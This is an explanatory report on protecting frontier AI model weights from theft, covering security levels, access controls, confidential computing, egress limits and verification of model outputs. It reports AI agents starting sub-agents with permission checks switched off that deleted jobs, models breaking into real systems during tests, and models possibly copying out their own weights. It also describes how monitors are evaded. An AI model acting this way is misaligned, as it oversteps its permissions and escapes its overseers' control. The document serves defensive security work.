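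Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that they have not set the limits on outgoing data. They doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and they say that existing methods for screening incoming data would not stop a sophisticated attacker. If long-distance links prove impossible to secure, a developer might have to give up training a model across several sites.

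A second extension covers the unpublished methods that developers use to build models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) identify 44 routes by which these methods could leak and define five more security levels for protecting them in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report from July. They found that careless conversations and other human weaknesses were a serious risk whatever the attacker's resources. For the new levels, they assume that the weights are suitably protected too, partly because a copy of the weights can reveal some of the methods. A developer can still aim for different levels, for example SL4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

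### Where leading developers stand

No public audit assigns a developer a level, so the available figures are outsiders' judgements.

| Date | Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Thiergart | Most finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, some much lower | Contact with the companies |
| Mid-2026 | *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Broadly SL3, with some SL4 measures | Company documents and reported incidents |

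In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the task force's co-lead, said a few of the most advanced companies might be starting on SL4. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) cites Anthropic's published risk report as evidence of this. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run and limits outgoing data. It enforces that limit through its network, whereas SL4 requires hardware enforcement. According to the essay, OpenAI might be doing something similar, but fewer details are public.

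Both estimates could be too generous. The same essay describes several lapses at Anthropic in March and April 2026, including the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, and concludes that the company's baseline security was low. SL3 requires suppliers to be about as secure as the developer, so a company whose systems outsiders can access through a contractor has not fully met it. Weights are also only as safe as their least protected copy, as the experience of Fireworks AI's customers showed.

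SL5 is further away. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimated that frontier companies were at least several years from even a minimal version. Researchers rely on a great deal of outside software, some of it maintained by hobbyists, and a company cannot replace all of it quickly. A security team also cannot change a company's habits just by announcing new rules.

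### A level names an attacker, not a result

It is hard to check whether a system would "likely" stop a crime syndicate or an intelligence agency, because RAND attaches no probability or time period to the word. A year without a known theft proves little, since the victim may not have noticed one. RAND published scores only for attacks on a company with basic security, not for attacks on one at SL3 or SL4, so there is no figure for how much moving up a level reduces the risk.

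The attacker classes at least give testers something to imitate. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford to hire ten experienced professionals for several months, on a budget of $1 million, to try to steal its weights. If the team succeeds, the company is not at SL3. A test on the scale of OC4 would be expensive but possible. Nobody can rehearse a billion-dollar state operation, so claims to have reached SL5 will rest much more on argument than on tests.

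A developer could also tick off every measure on a list and remain insecure. It might set up an insider-threat programme that never investigates anyone, or protect its main copy of the weights but forget an old checkpoint. RAND warns that its lists are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They are still useful for finding gaps, since a developer that lacks half the measures for SL3 is probably not at SL3.

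The SL5 draft has moved closer to a compliance regime, so who does the checking matters more. It lets the developer's own security chief sign off on secure buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives real assurance compared with government accreditation. The sign-off alone probably gives little, because the security chief works for the company seeking the certificate.

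The levels also measure protection against copying, not sabotage. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that an attacker who cannot steal terabytes of weights might still insert corrupted training data and so turn a model against its developer. The SL5 draft covers this threat, but its main defence is to screen incoming data, a method the draft itself describes as inadequate.

### What capable AI does to the attacker classes

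In 2024 RAND estimated that amateurs had at most a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day, compared with 60 to 80% for OC3. It listed seven routes of attack as likely to change very quickly, including tricking employees and cracking passwords, but not zero-days. By May 2025, someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux operating system, according to Thiergart. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. It adds that models such as Mythos Preview may now rival some of the most sophisticated attackers.

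AI can find software flaws and write convincing emails, but it doesn't give its user a spy inside the company, a tap on a telephone network or a government's legal protection. An amateur with a strong model might therefore attack software as well as an OC3 group but still be an amateur at everything else. Such an attacker doesn't fit on RAND's single scale, because each class is supposed to have all the abilities of the classes below it and none of the abilities that distinguish the classes above.

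The framework can be defended on the grounds that RAND defined the classes by what an operation is comparable to, not by who runs it. If one person with AI can do the work of ten professionals, the operation belongs in OC3 and the developer needs SL3. On this reading the definitions still work, but many more people can now mount an OC3 attack, and SL2 protects against far fewer of the attackers a developer will face. The 2024 scores and lists of measures still need updating. Defenders have AI too, and *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that it will help them a lot with finding and fixing flaws. The benefit may be smaller for software that a company writes for itself to avoid outside suppliers, because fewer people use it and notice its bugs.

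The developer's own models may also become a threat. Thiergart argues that companies should treat advanced models as a new kind of insider, since a model might try to copy its own weights out. RAND designed its insider class with people in mind. The SL5 draft recognises the problem but leaves measures aimed specifically at AI insiders to a later version. Many of its defences against states would also help.

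*Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that moving from SL2 to SL4 is worthwhile even if SL5 is years away, because it matters how many groups can steal a model, and which ones. An intelligence agency that stole one would have reasons to keep it away from terrorists and rival states, while a criminal gang might sell it to anyone. This is a good argument for the middle levels, though it depends on the agency guarding its copy better than the developer did.

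## Access controls on staff, partners and software

Some people and programs at a developer need to read the weights to train, test or run the model. Limiting their access also helps against outsiders, because a computer treats an intruder with an employee's login as that employee. RAND therefore expected measures against insiders to reduce the risk from anyone able to impersonate one.

### One request to read the weights

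Suppose an engineer has to convert a new model's weights to a smaller number format before launch. The conversion program must read the complete weight file, so the engineer asks for access to it.

The storage system first checks the identity of anyone requesting access. A password is weak proof of identity because a fake login page can collect it. Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* lists hardware security keys among the company's controls. These small devices respond only to the genuine site's address, so a fake page gets nothing it can use. Attackers therefore look for ways around the check, such as persuading a help desk to reset a login. Automated accounts are also vulnerable, since programmers sometimes leave the accounts' credentials in published code. RAND cites a programmer who scanned a public library of Python software and found 57 working keys to Amazon cloud accounts.

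Anthropic lets only approved, company-managed devices log in to systems that contain weights, and it rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations. These checks should make stolen credentials useless on the thief's own machine. Meta's LLaMA download link had no such protection and worked for anyone. A device check fails when the attacker controls an approved laptop, so Anthropic also blocks unapproved software from running on employees' devices.

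The engineer then states a purpose, such as reading one model's weights for a specific conversion. The system should grant read-only access to that model for that conversion and nothing more, so that a request about one model doesn't open the whole archive. In practice, engineers tend to give vague purposes such as "debugging", and administrators find it easier to add someone to a group with broad permissions than to work out what the task needs.

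A second employee has to approve the request, so one stolen account or one dishonest person is not enough. The usual failure is that the approver says yes out of habit. Anthropic found a similar problem with its coding agent, a program that writes and runs software and asks its user before running certain commands. Users seemed poor at catching harmful commands with even simple disguises, probably because almost every command they saw was harmless. A colleague who approves thirty routine requests a week is likely to become just as careless. It helps to keep such requests rare and to choose an approver who understands the work and does not report to the person asking.

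Access should expire when the job is done. Anthropic makes holders of its most powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen session is useful. But an hour is still enough to copy about 0.7 terabytes, or half of a 4-bit model the size of Kimi K3, at the 200 megabytes per second that Presser apparently got from Meta's server. Time limits therefore need to work alongside limits on outgoing data, which the next section covers.

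The system logs who read which files, how much they read and from which machine, and stores the log where the engineer cannot edit it. Logs often fail because someone has created an exemption. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting at Anthropic switched off the filters against biological weapons for contractors who rate the company's models, along with the record of anything those filters would have flagged, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Nobody noticed for eleven months, partly because the missing filters left no trace in the log.

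Someone then has to check in the log whether the engineer did what the request described. Software can help by flagging unusual activity, such as a job that reads the same files twice or sends them to an unfamiliar server. Decoys are also useful. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to set up fake model weights that no employee has any reason to open, so that any attempt to read them would set off an alarm. The plan appears in the history of Anthropic's safety rules on its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (Anthropic, 2026). Review fails when reviewers get more alerts than they can handle, or when the person who approved the request also reviews the log.

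Finally, the system removes the engineer's permission, and the engineer deletes any working copy. This is probably the easiest step to skip, because the work is already finished and skipping it breaks nothing. People change teams and keep their old permissions, and a temporary file from a conversion job can sit on a server for years.

### A list of every copy

These controls don't protect a copy that the company has forgotten, so RAND treats gathering the copies onto a few monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other controls. No one can check a claim such as "only 40 people can read the weights" unless the company knows where all the copies are.

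For each copy of the weights, a useful inventory records the model and version, the location, the number format, the person responsible, everyone and everything that can read it, the reason it exists and its deletion date. It should cover checkpoints, backups, compressed versions, and copies held by cloud hosts and evaluators. Searching all company storage is better than asking each team for a list, which will miss forgotten copies. The search should look for very large files and for files whose digital fingerprint matches a known set of weights. A compressed copy's fingerprint will not match, so the search also needs to look at file sizes and at which programs have read the originals.

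Anthropic uses its cloud providers' settings to prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. The inventory then goes out of date more slowly, but this only works for storage the company controls. RAND cites a 2023 storage mistake by Microsoft's AI researchers that exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, several times the size of a frontier model.

Each extra copy is another place to break in, and each extra reader is another person whom someone could bribe, trick or hack. A made-up rate shows how this adds up. If each reader independently had a 0.1% chance per year of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ for n readers:

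| People who can read the weights | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 20 | 2% |

Some people pose more risk than others, so shortening the list of people who can read the model weights helps less if the riskiest stay on it. If the list is very short, work stops when the few people on it are asleep or leave. Still, cutting the list from a thousand people to a hundred is one of the cheapest improvements a developer can make, provided the nine hundred removed can still do their jobs.

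### Running a model without reading its weights

Most staff, partners and software can work without access to the file of model weights, because they need only the model's answers. Only the account of the server that runs the model needs permission to read the file. Researchers who want more than answers can use an interface that, for example, trains a variant of the model on their data or measures what happens inside the network, and returns only the results. RAND notes that such interfaces make the trade-off between security and productivity much easier to manage.

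An interface to the weights has to be simple to be safe. RAND recommends that any code that touches them offer only basic operations and use as little outside software as possible. If researchers can run any program with access to the weights, one of them can write a program that prints the weights out.

Even a narrow interface leaks some information about the model behind it. RAND cites work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who in 2024 extracted a small part of a commercial language model using only its public interface. This was far from stealing the whole model, but it gave developers a reason to restrict the numerical detail their interfaces return. Distillation also works through an interface.

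Access is harder to control for engineers who maintain the server software. They may not have permission to read the weights, but their code does, and a few extra lines could send a copy elsewhere. Anthropic's 2024 plan therefore requires a colleague to review every change to production code, in addition to the approvals for access itself. Without that review, a company could limit read access to a few people while many others could still gain it at any time by changing the code.

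### Insiders, human and otherwise

Employers vet staff mostly at hiring, when they check identity, work history and perhaps finances and foreign ties. This catches some planted employees and people with a record of theft, but it reveals little about someone who later falls into debt or is threatened by a foreign government. For SL4, RAND adds occasional tests of employees' integrity.

Separation of duties limits what an insider can do alone. The engineer who writes the loading code should not be able to install it without help, and the administrator who grants access should not control the log. Separating duties does not stop two people who work together, but a thief who must recruit a colleague takes a much bigger risk of being reported.

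Anthropic says that AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stronger set of safeguards, covers most non-state attackers but not "sophisticated insiders". The February report defines these as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. This definition does not depend on skill and includes everyone who could use the approval process described above, so Anthropic does not claim it can stop the people best placed to take the file. Before May 2025, its policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so a developer could meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of SL3.

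Monitoring is meant to catch what vetting and separation miss. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a target of January 2027 for an "eyes on everything" state. The company would keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems.

These measures have real costs:

- **Research speed.** Researchers run many small experiments, and waiting an hour for an approval can spoil an afternoon. Anthropic has built prototypes of isolated work environments partly to measure how much productivity they would cost. In May 2026 it doubted that fully isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, though by October it planned to move some systems that run models into isolated environments soon.
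- **Privacy.** Detailed logs of what employees type and read can include customers' data and personal messages. A small minority of Anthropic's staff were exempt from its monitoring of coding agents in February, for example because they worked with user data that needed more privacy than the monitoring could provide.
- **Trust.** Colleagues are often the first to notice that someone is behaving strangely. If they think the insider programme treats everyone as a suspect, or singles out foreign staff, they may be less willing to report it.

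These burdens are easiest to justify for the small group who can read or redirect the weights and hard to justify for everyone else, which is another reason to keep that group small.

Insiders increasingly include AI agents. A program that can use credentials is an insider whether or not it is malicious, and it works faster than any human reviewer. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing read 956 stored secrets in the company's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

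An incident at Anthropic shows how an agent can get around controls designed for people. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company was not logging that employee's AI use or monitoring the new agents, so it found out only because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete just its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the problem. However, *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company as acknowledging that its monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" on such systems.

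Anthropic's main tool for watching agents is another AI model that reads what they do. In February it flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Further models narrowed these down, and a researcher read around 20 full transcripts. The monitor caught 91% of 187 staged attacks in one test, and 98% and 100% in two smaller tests. Those are good results, but some of the staged attacks came from much older models, and a more capable agent might hide its actions better. The monitor also can't catch attacks in traffic it doesn't check. By August, Anthropic was checking all the reasoning from its most common agent tools but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. As ai.rud.is points out, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating that month all happened in the traffic checked at that lower rate.

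Least privilege suggests that each agent should have its own account, with fewer permissions than the person who started it. The agent should not be able to approve requests for access, and any agents it starts should have the same limits.

### Cloud hosts, contractors and evaluators

Anthropic sells its main models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its weights run in data centres that other companies operate. Those companies' technicians do not go through Anthropic's approval process. The critical essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage, which should include espionage by its hosts. There is no public sign that any host has attempted this. But a developer cannot itself vet another company's staff, so it has to rely on contracts, the host's own controls, and the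 encryption and special hardware discussed in the next section.

Contractors usually need only a model's answers, but they are still a risk because there are many of them and the developer may know little about them. Anthropic accidentally switched off the filters for about 50,000 contractors. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors screened people poorly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought a malicious person could probably have got hired at one of the vendors before April 2026. A search of the old conversations found no clear misuse, and none of the contractors had access to weights.

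Outside evaluators often need a model with its safeguards removed to test what it can do. The developer can host that version and give them a private interface, but the evaluators' own systems can still create risks. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during tests. An error in a third party's test environment had given the models internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A developer that gives an evaluator access therefore needs to inspect the evaluator's test environment as well as vet its staff.

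### The Claude Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It restricted the release so that selected organisations could fix their systems before attackers had a similar model. The company named a dozen launch partners, including itself, and gave access to about 40 more organisations.

Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that outsiders had been using the model since the first day. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) summarises its account. The group, from a private online forum, used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. It guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's usual naming pattern, with the help of details from the Mercor breach. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. It had reportedly been using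 the model regularly but avoiding hacking tasks so as not to be noticed. Bloomberg's source also claimed the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no indication that the activity had spread beyond that vendor or affected its own systems.

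Anthropic published more details in its second risk report in August. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks without its filters against biological weapons. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. It found that nobody had accessed weights or customer data.

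Anthropic and Bloomberg are probably describing the same incident, since the model, month and length of access match. However, Bloomberg described one contractor at a firm that evaluates models, while Anthropic described several at firms that label data. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed the guessed address, the use of the Mercor data or the claim about other unreleased models.

On either account this was unauthorised use, and neither Bloomberg nor Anthropic reported that anyone took the weights.

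Of the steps above, the missing one was a check on purpose. A key from a data-labelling platform should not have opened the company's most restricted model. Checking the contractors' identity would not have stopped them, because they had a legitimate reason to be on the platform. An unpublished web address is not reliable protection either, because it is easy to guess if the company names all its models in the same way. Monitoring also failed, since the warning came from outside the company.

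The security executive David Lindner thought unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model was bound to happen, because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). His reasoning is persuasive, though the people who got in came through a vendor, not a launch partner. The article also quotes Lindner as saying that China must already have breached the model, but this is a guess, and nothing published about the case supports it.

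### Three ways to give researchers access

Independent researchers find flaws that developers miss, so shutting them out completely would leave some flaws undiscovered. A developer can let them download the weights, work with the weights on a secure remote system, or use the model through a programming interface.

| | Download | Secure remote environment | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|---|
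| What researchers can do | Anything, including retraining and taking the network apart | Most experiments on the weights, using approved tools | Send prompts, and sometimes train variants or see probabilities |
| What can leak | The complete model | Results, and possibly weights if the checks on outgoing files fail | Answers, which can be used for distillation, and login details |
| After a problem, the developer can | Ask for the copy back | Close the account | Close the account |
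| Main cost | Loss of control | Computing power and staff to check results | Some questions stay out of reach |

Meta chose downloads for LLaMA. They suit a model whose publication the developer could live with, since any recipient can publish it.

An interface is enough for most research on a model's behaviour, such as testing whether it gives dangerous advice. It is less suitable for studying how the network produces its answers, or whether retraining could remove its safety training. For those questions, a secure remote environment is the best compromise. Researchers log in to a machine that holds the weights, run their experiments there, and take out only results that someone has checked. Statistical agencies have long given researchers access to confidential records in a similar way.

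If the developer runs the remote environment, it can see what its critics are testing and can slow them down or turn them away. An independent host would reduce this problem but would hold another copy of the weights. Anthropic has committed to placing independent evaluators inside the company with deeper access than outside testers normally get. It has also set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support this and protect the evaluators' independence.

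### What the leading developers say they do

Anthropic publishes the most detail. In October 2024 it described approval by a colleague, temporary access and research tools without direct access to weights as non-binding plans, and said that many of its planned measures were already in place. In May 2025 its report on introducing ASL-3 listed two-party authorisation and control of the software on employees' computers. The February 2026 report lists ten controls, including most of those in the engineer's example. The August report also lists ten, but blacks out caveats on six without identifying which six. Hiding weaknesses from attackers is reasonable, but it also prevents outsiders from telling which controls have exceptions.

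OpenAI tightened its rules in 2026 after the July incident and early signs that its Astra model might be extremely capable at hacking. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI now requires isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection of weights and broader monitoring for work on Astra and other models with hacking skills. OpenAI (2026) later released GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its own rules. "Stronger protection" is vague, and the list omits how many people can read Astra's weights and who approves their requests.

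The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels by reference to RAND's, but does not set out access controls the way Anthropic does. Outsiders can learn from it which attackers the company wants to stop, but little about how it intends to stop them.

All three companies are describing their own systems. To check those descriptions, an oversight body would need to see the inventory, the list of readers and a sample of real access requests, and then try to get in without permission (see the section on testing).

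## Encryption, protected hardware and limits on outgoing data

Access controls sometimes fail, and a cloud host's technicians never go through the developer's controls. Encryption and protected hardware are meant to make the weights unreadable to someone who reaches them, and limits on outgoing data are meant to make copying them out too slow to be practical.

### Stored, moving and in use

Weights can be stored on a disk, moving between machines, or in use by a chip. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key, a short secret number, can read it. Encrypting weights is routine while they are stored or moving, because no chip needs to calculate with them then.

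Weights in use are harder to protect, because the chip has to compute with the unencrypted numbers. An ordinary server decrypts the weights as it loads them and keeps a readable copy in memory while the model runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists who could read that copy: whoever controls the host's operating system or the software that divides the machine between customers, another customer who breaks through that division, and anyone with physical access.

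Encryption also makes the security of the weights depend partly on the key, which is typically only 32 bytes long even when the weights take up terabytes. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out that a thief who has copied an encrypted backup needs only the key to read it, and the key is too small for a limit on file transfers to catch. They recommend keeping keys in protected hardware, logging every restored backup and changing the keys when a model moves from training to serving customers.

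Who holds the key determines whom the encryption protects against. If a cloud host stores both the encrypted weights and the key, encryption protects the weights from someone who steals a disk but not from the host's staff. If the developer keeps the key and supplies it only when the model starts, the host's staff can still read the weights from memory afterwards unless special hardware prevents it.

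### How a trusted execution environment works

Confidential computing, which RAND recommended, runs software inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the rest of the machine, including its administrators. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how a key service can use it to release weights. For a developer that rents servers, the process would look like this:

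1. The host starts the developer's software inside a protected virtual machine. The processor records a measurement, a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. The software asks the developer's key service for a challenge, a random number that works only once.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the measurement and the challenge. The GPU, the AI chip that does most of the calculation, signs one about its own settings. These signed statements are called attestation.
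4. The key service checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers, that nobody has revoked the certificates, that the challenge is fresh and that the measurement matches approved software.
5. If everything matches, the service sends the decryption key in a form that only this protected machine can open. Otherwise it sends nothing.
6. The software decrypts the weights inside the environment and loads them onto the GPUs over encrypted connections.

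The challenge prevents an attacker from reusing an old statement from before someone tampered with the machine. The GPU needs its own check because the host controls which GPU to attach. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about AI models, treats the GPU as untrusted until it supplies evidence of its configuration.

Attestation shows which software is running but not whether that software is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that lets a user print out the weights, every check will still pass. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might also get weights out by combining several operations that are each permitted on their own. Current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. One remedy is to allow only a few large operations that the developer has checked singly and together, though that makes the software harder to write.

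### What the developer still has to trust

The developer no longer has to trust the host's administrators, but it must trust the chip makers' designs, their built-in software and the secret keys that sign attestations. Researchers have broken some of these protections.

In 2025, the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks used a small device placed between a server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the processor always encrypting the same data at the same memory address in the same way, which means someone watching the encrypted data can learn from repetitions. Fixing this weakness requires changing the hardware. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail recovered a key that Intel's system relies on for attestation. The same paper describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret behind their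 attestation keys.

Losing such a key is worse than losing one machine's secrets, because whoever holds it can sign a false statement that an ordinary computer is a protected one. The key service may then send that computer the key that decrypts the weights. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature cannot show whether someone has already taken the signing key out of the hardware. A well-designed key service would therefore also check that the request comes from a particular machine in a known data centre.

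*TEE Anchor* argues that guarded data centres are less exposed to physical attacks. This is true of attacks by outsiders, but it is less reassuring to a developer worried about the host, because the guards and technicians work for the host. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop.

Sources also disagree about whether Nvidia's chips encrypt the weights in the GPU's own memory:

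| Source | Is GPU memory encrypted in confidential mode? |
|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) | Not on the H100; the newer B100 adds it |
| *C8s* (2026) | Yes |
| Asad and Grunseid | Yes, in a study of the B200 |
| *CloakLM* | No, on both generations; the chip only controls who may read it |

According to the more detailed accounts, someone who can get past the H100's access rules can read its memory. It is unclear whether this is also true of the newer generation, so a developer that relies on this protection should get a written answer from Nvidia.

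According to *CloakLM*, the largest protected area available covers a single rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin machines. Connections between racks need separate encryption, and one unprotected machine in the group is enough to expose the weights it holds.

### What the protection costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid tested a server with eight B200 chips with protection on and off. With well-configured software, protection reduced the speed of answering users by about 1 to 3%. With standard software, the reduction could reach 30 to 40%, and training ran 10 to 13% slower. Most of the avoidable slowdown came from sending the GPU many small commands, each of which took about 12 microseconds longer over the encrypted channel. In a synthetic test, bundling a whole step into one command cut the slowdown from 2.4 times to 1.04 times.

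Both researchers work for a confidential computing company and measured speed but did not test whether the protection holds. *CloakLM* cites earlier work that puts the added delay at roughly 10 to 20%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly steady loss of speed, though the larger of its two models reached its limit at fewer simultaneous requests than it did without protection. Even so, a slowdown of a few percent is worth accepting to protect a frontier model, at least when the model is only answering users.

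The operational drawbacks may matter more. Confidential mode disables some of the tools engineers use to find out why a model is slow, because those tools could reveal protected data. Gekker and colleagues add that companies are unsure how to investigate a security incident when they can't look inside the protected environment.

### How egress limits work

A trusted execution environment does little against an attacker who has taken over the approved software. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a system in a given time, can still help. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, however they broke in.

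Limits on outgoing data suit language models because the weights are far larger than the answers. A thief with a connection of 100 gigabits per second could send out a 4-bit copy of a model the size of Kimi K3, about 1.4 terabytes, in under two minutes. If the model's service sends out 90 gigabytes of text a day, or 45 million answers of two kilobytes each, the developer could cap outgoing data at 100 gigabytes a day. A thief who used the entire allowance would then need two weeks, and customers would notice on the first day that their answers had stopped. A thief who used only the spare 10 gigabytes a day would need 140 days.

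The extra time gives the security team a chance to notice and stop a theft that takes days or weeks. If the theft takes many months, the model may no longer be worth having by the end, as Rinberg and colleagues point out. But the cap has to cover all sites together because, they warn, an attacker who controlled 10,000 servers could take a ten-thousandth of the weights from each and could finish before anyone reacted.

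Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced "preliminary" egress limits, which restrict outgoing data, in May 2025. The system can detect and block unusual outgoing traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. Setting the limits had already required the company to learn what data was leaving its systems and why, which also helped it detect intrusions. In its longer report on the new safeguards, Anthropic said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that it saw egress limits as a step towards that.

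Some legitimate work strains a tight cap:

- **Images, audio and video.** A short video can take up as much space as thousands of text answers, so a cap that suits a video service may be too loose to protect its weights.
- **Detailed numerical output.** Some customers and researchers want probabilities for many possible words, which take far more space than the words themselves.
- **Copying the model to a new data centre.** This sends out exactly what the cap is meant to keep in.
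- **Training across several sites.** The sites have to exchange large updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative alternative, carrying updates between sites on physical media once a day.

Developers will be tempted to exempt large transfers from the cap on outgoing data, and an attacker will look for the exemption. It is safer to give each large transfer its own approval, destination and size limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that text generally compresses much better than weights, so a developer that compresses answers before they leave can lower the cap without turning customers away. The paper also sketches a stricter design, in which the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker model, and the weaker model writes the full reply.

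*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends capping transfers between components inside the data centre as well as uploads out of it. For example, a storage server has to send the complete weights to the machine that runs the model, but that machine never needs to send terabytes to the one that handles billing. A cap on the second connection stops an intruder from quietly collecting the weights on a less protected machine before uploading them.

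If software on an ordinary network device caps outgoing data, an attacker who takes over that device can raise the cap, so RAND recommends that hardware enforce the cap at its higher security levels. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

### Checking answers for hidden data

Even a strict cap on outgoing data has to let the model's answers reach customers. An attacker who controls the server running the model could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of those answers. Rinberg and colleagues propose catching this by recalculating what the model should have written.

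A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same prompt, model and seed, it should make nearly the same choices. The system therefore records every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server takes a random sample of these records and runs the trusted model over each prompt and answer. For every token, it estimates how likely an honest server would have been to pick it with that seed, and flags tokens that are too unlikely.

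The match is never perfect, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work, and an honest server therefore occasionally picks a different token. In the experiments, this could happen at about 2% of tokens. An attacker who wants to avoid being flagged can hide data only in the small differences that the verifier accepts.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with about 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 real user prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that hidden data could take up less than 0.5% of the capacity of the outgoing text, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one day.

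Checking also takes fairly little compute. The verifier already has the full answer, so it can examine all the tokens in one pass instead of generating them one by one. It can also check a random sample instead of every answer. If 1% of answers contained hidden data, a random sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

The researchers calculated the figure of 200 from a limit on how much could get through, and did not test it by trying to smuggle out a model. A real attacker would probably get less out, because the calculation assumes the attacker makes perfect use of every difference the verifier accepts. But the baseline is an attacker who can send any text at all, including gibberish that a much simpler filter would catch, so the improvement over simpler filters is probably smaller than 200 times.

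The paper is also inconsistent about false alarms. Its abstract gives a rate of under 10⁻², or 1% of honest tokens, but the main text gives 10⁻² percent, or 0.01%. The charts use percentages, so the lower figure is probably the intended one. A service that checked 250 million tokens a day would get 25,000 false flags a day at the lower rate and 2.5 million at the higher. Even 25,000 is too many to read one by one, so a security team would have to look for patterns by user, machine or period.

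The method depends on several conditions that a developer would have to create:

- The attacker controls the main server but not the verification server.
- Nobody can alter the records or leave an answer out of them.
- The attacker cannot predict which answers the verifier will check.
- The attacker cannot choose the seeds.
- No other route out exists, such as the timing of replies.

Commercial services may also be harder to check than the test models, because more normal variation in a model's answers leaves more room to hide data. When the researchers sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, its answers split two ways at about 5% of points. For a Llama model on their own machine, the answers split at only 0.2% of points. The researchers did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up answers in which a small model drafts text for the large one. The method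 can still be useful before anyone attacks, because it also finds ordinary bugs in the software that runs a model.

### Scrambling the layout in GPU memory

*CloakLM* deals with an attacker who can read a GPU's memory, or the connection that feeds it, from outside the developer's software. Standard software stores each layer of a model in large unbroken blocks, usually in order, so the attacker can fairly easily rebuild a working model from a raw copy of the memory.

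*CloakLM* loads a model's layers in random order and scatters their contents across memory in two-megabyte pieces. The software running the model keeps a map of their locations; without it, an outsider sees only scrambled pieces. The system also fills idle capacity on the connection with harmless traffic to slow anyone copying data over it.

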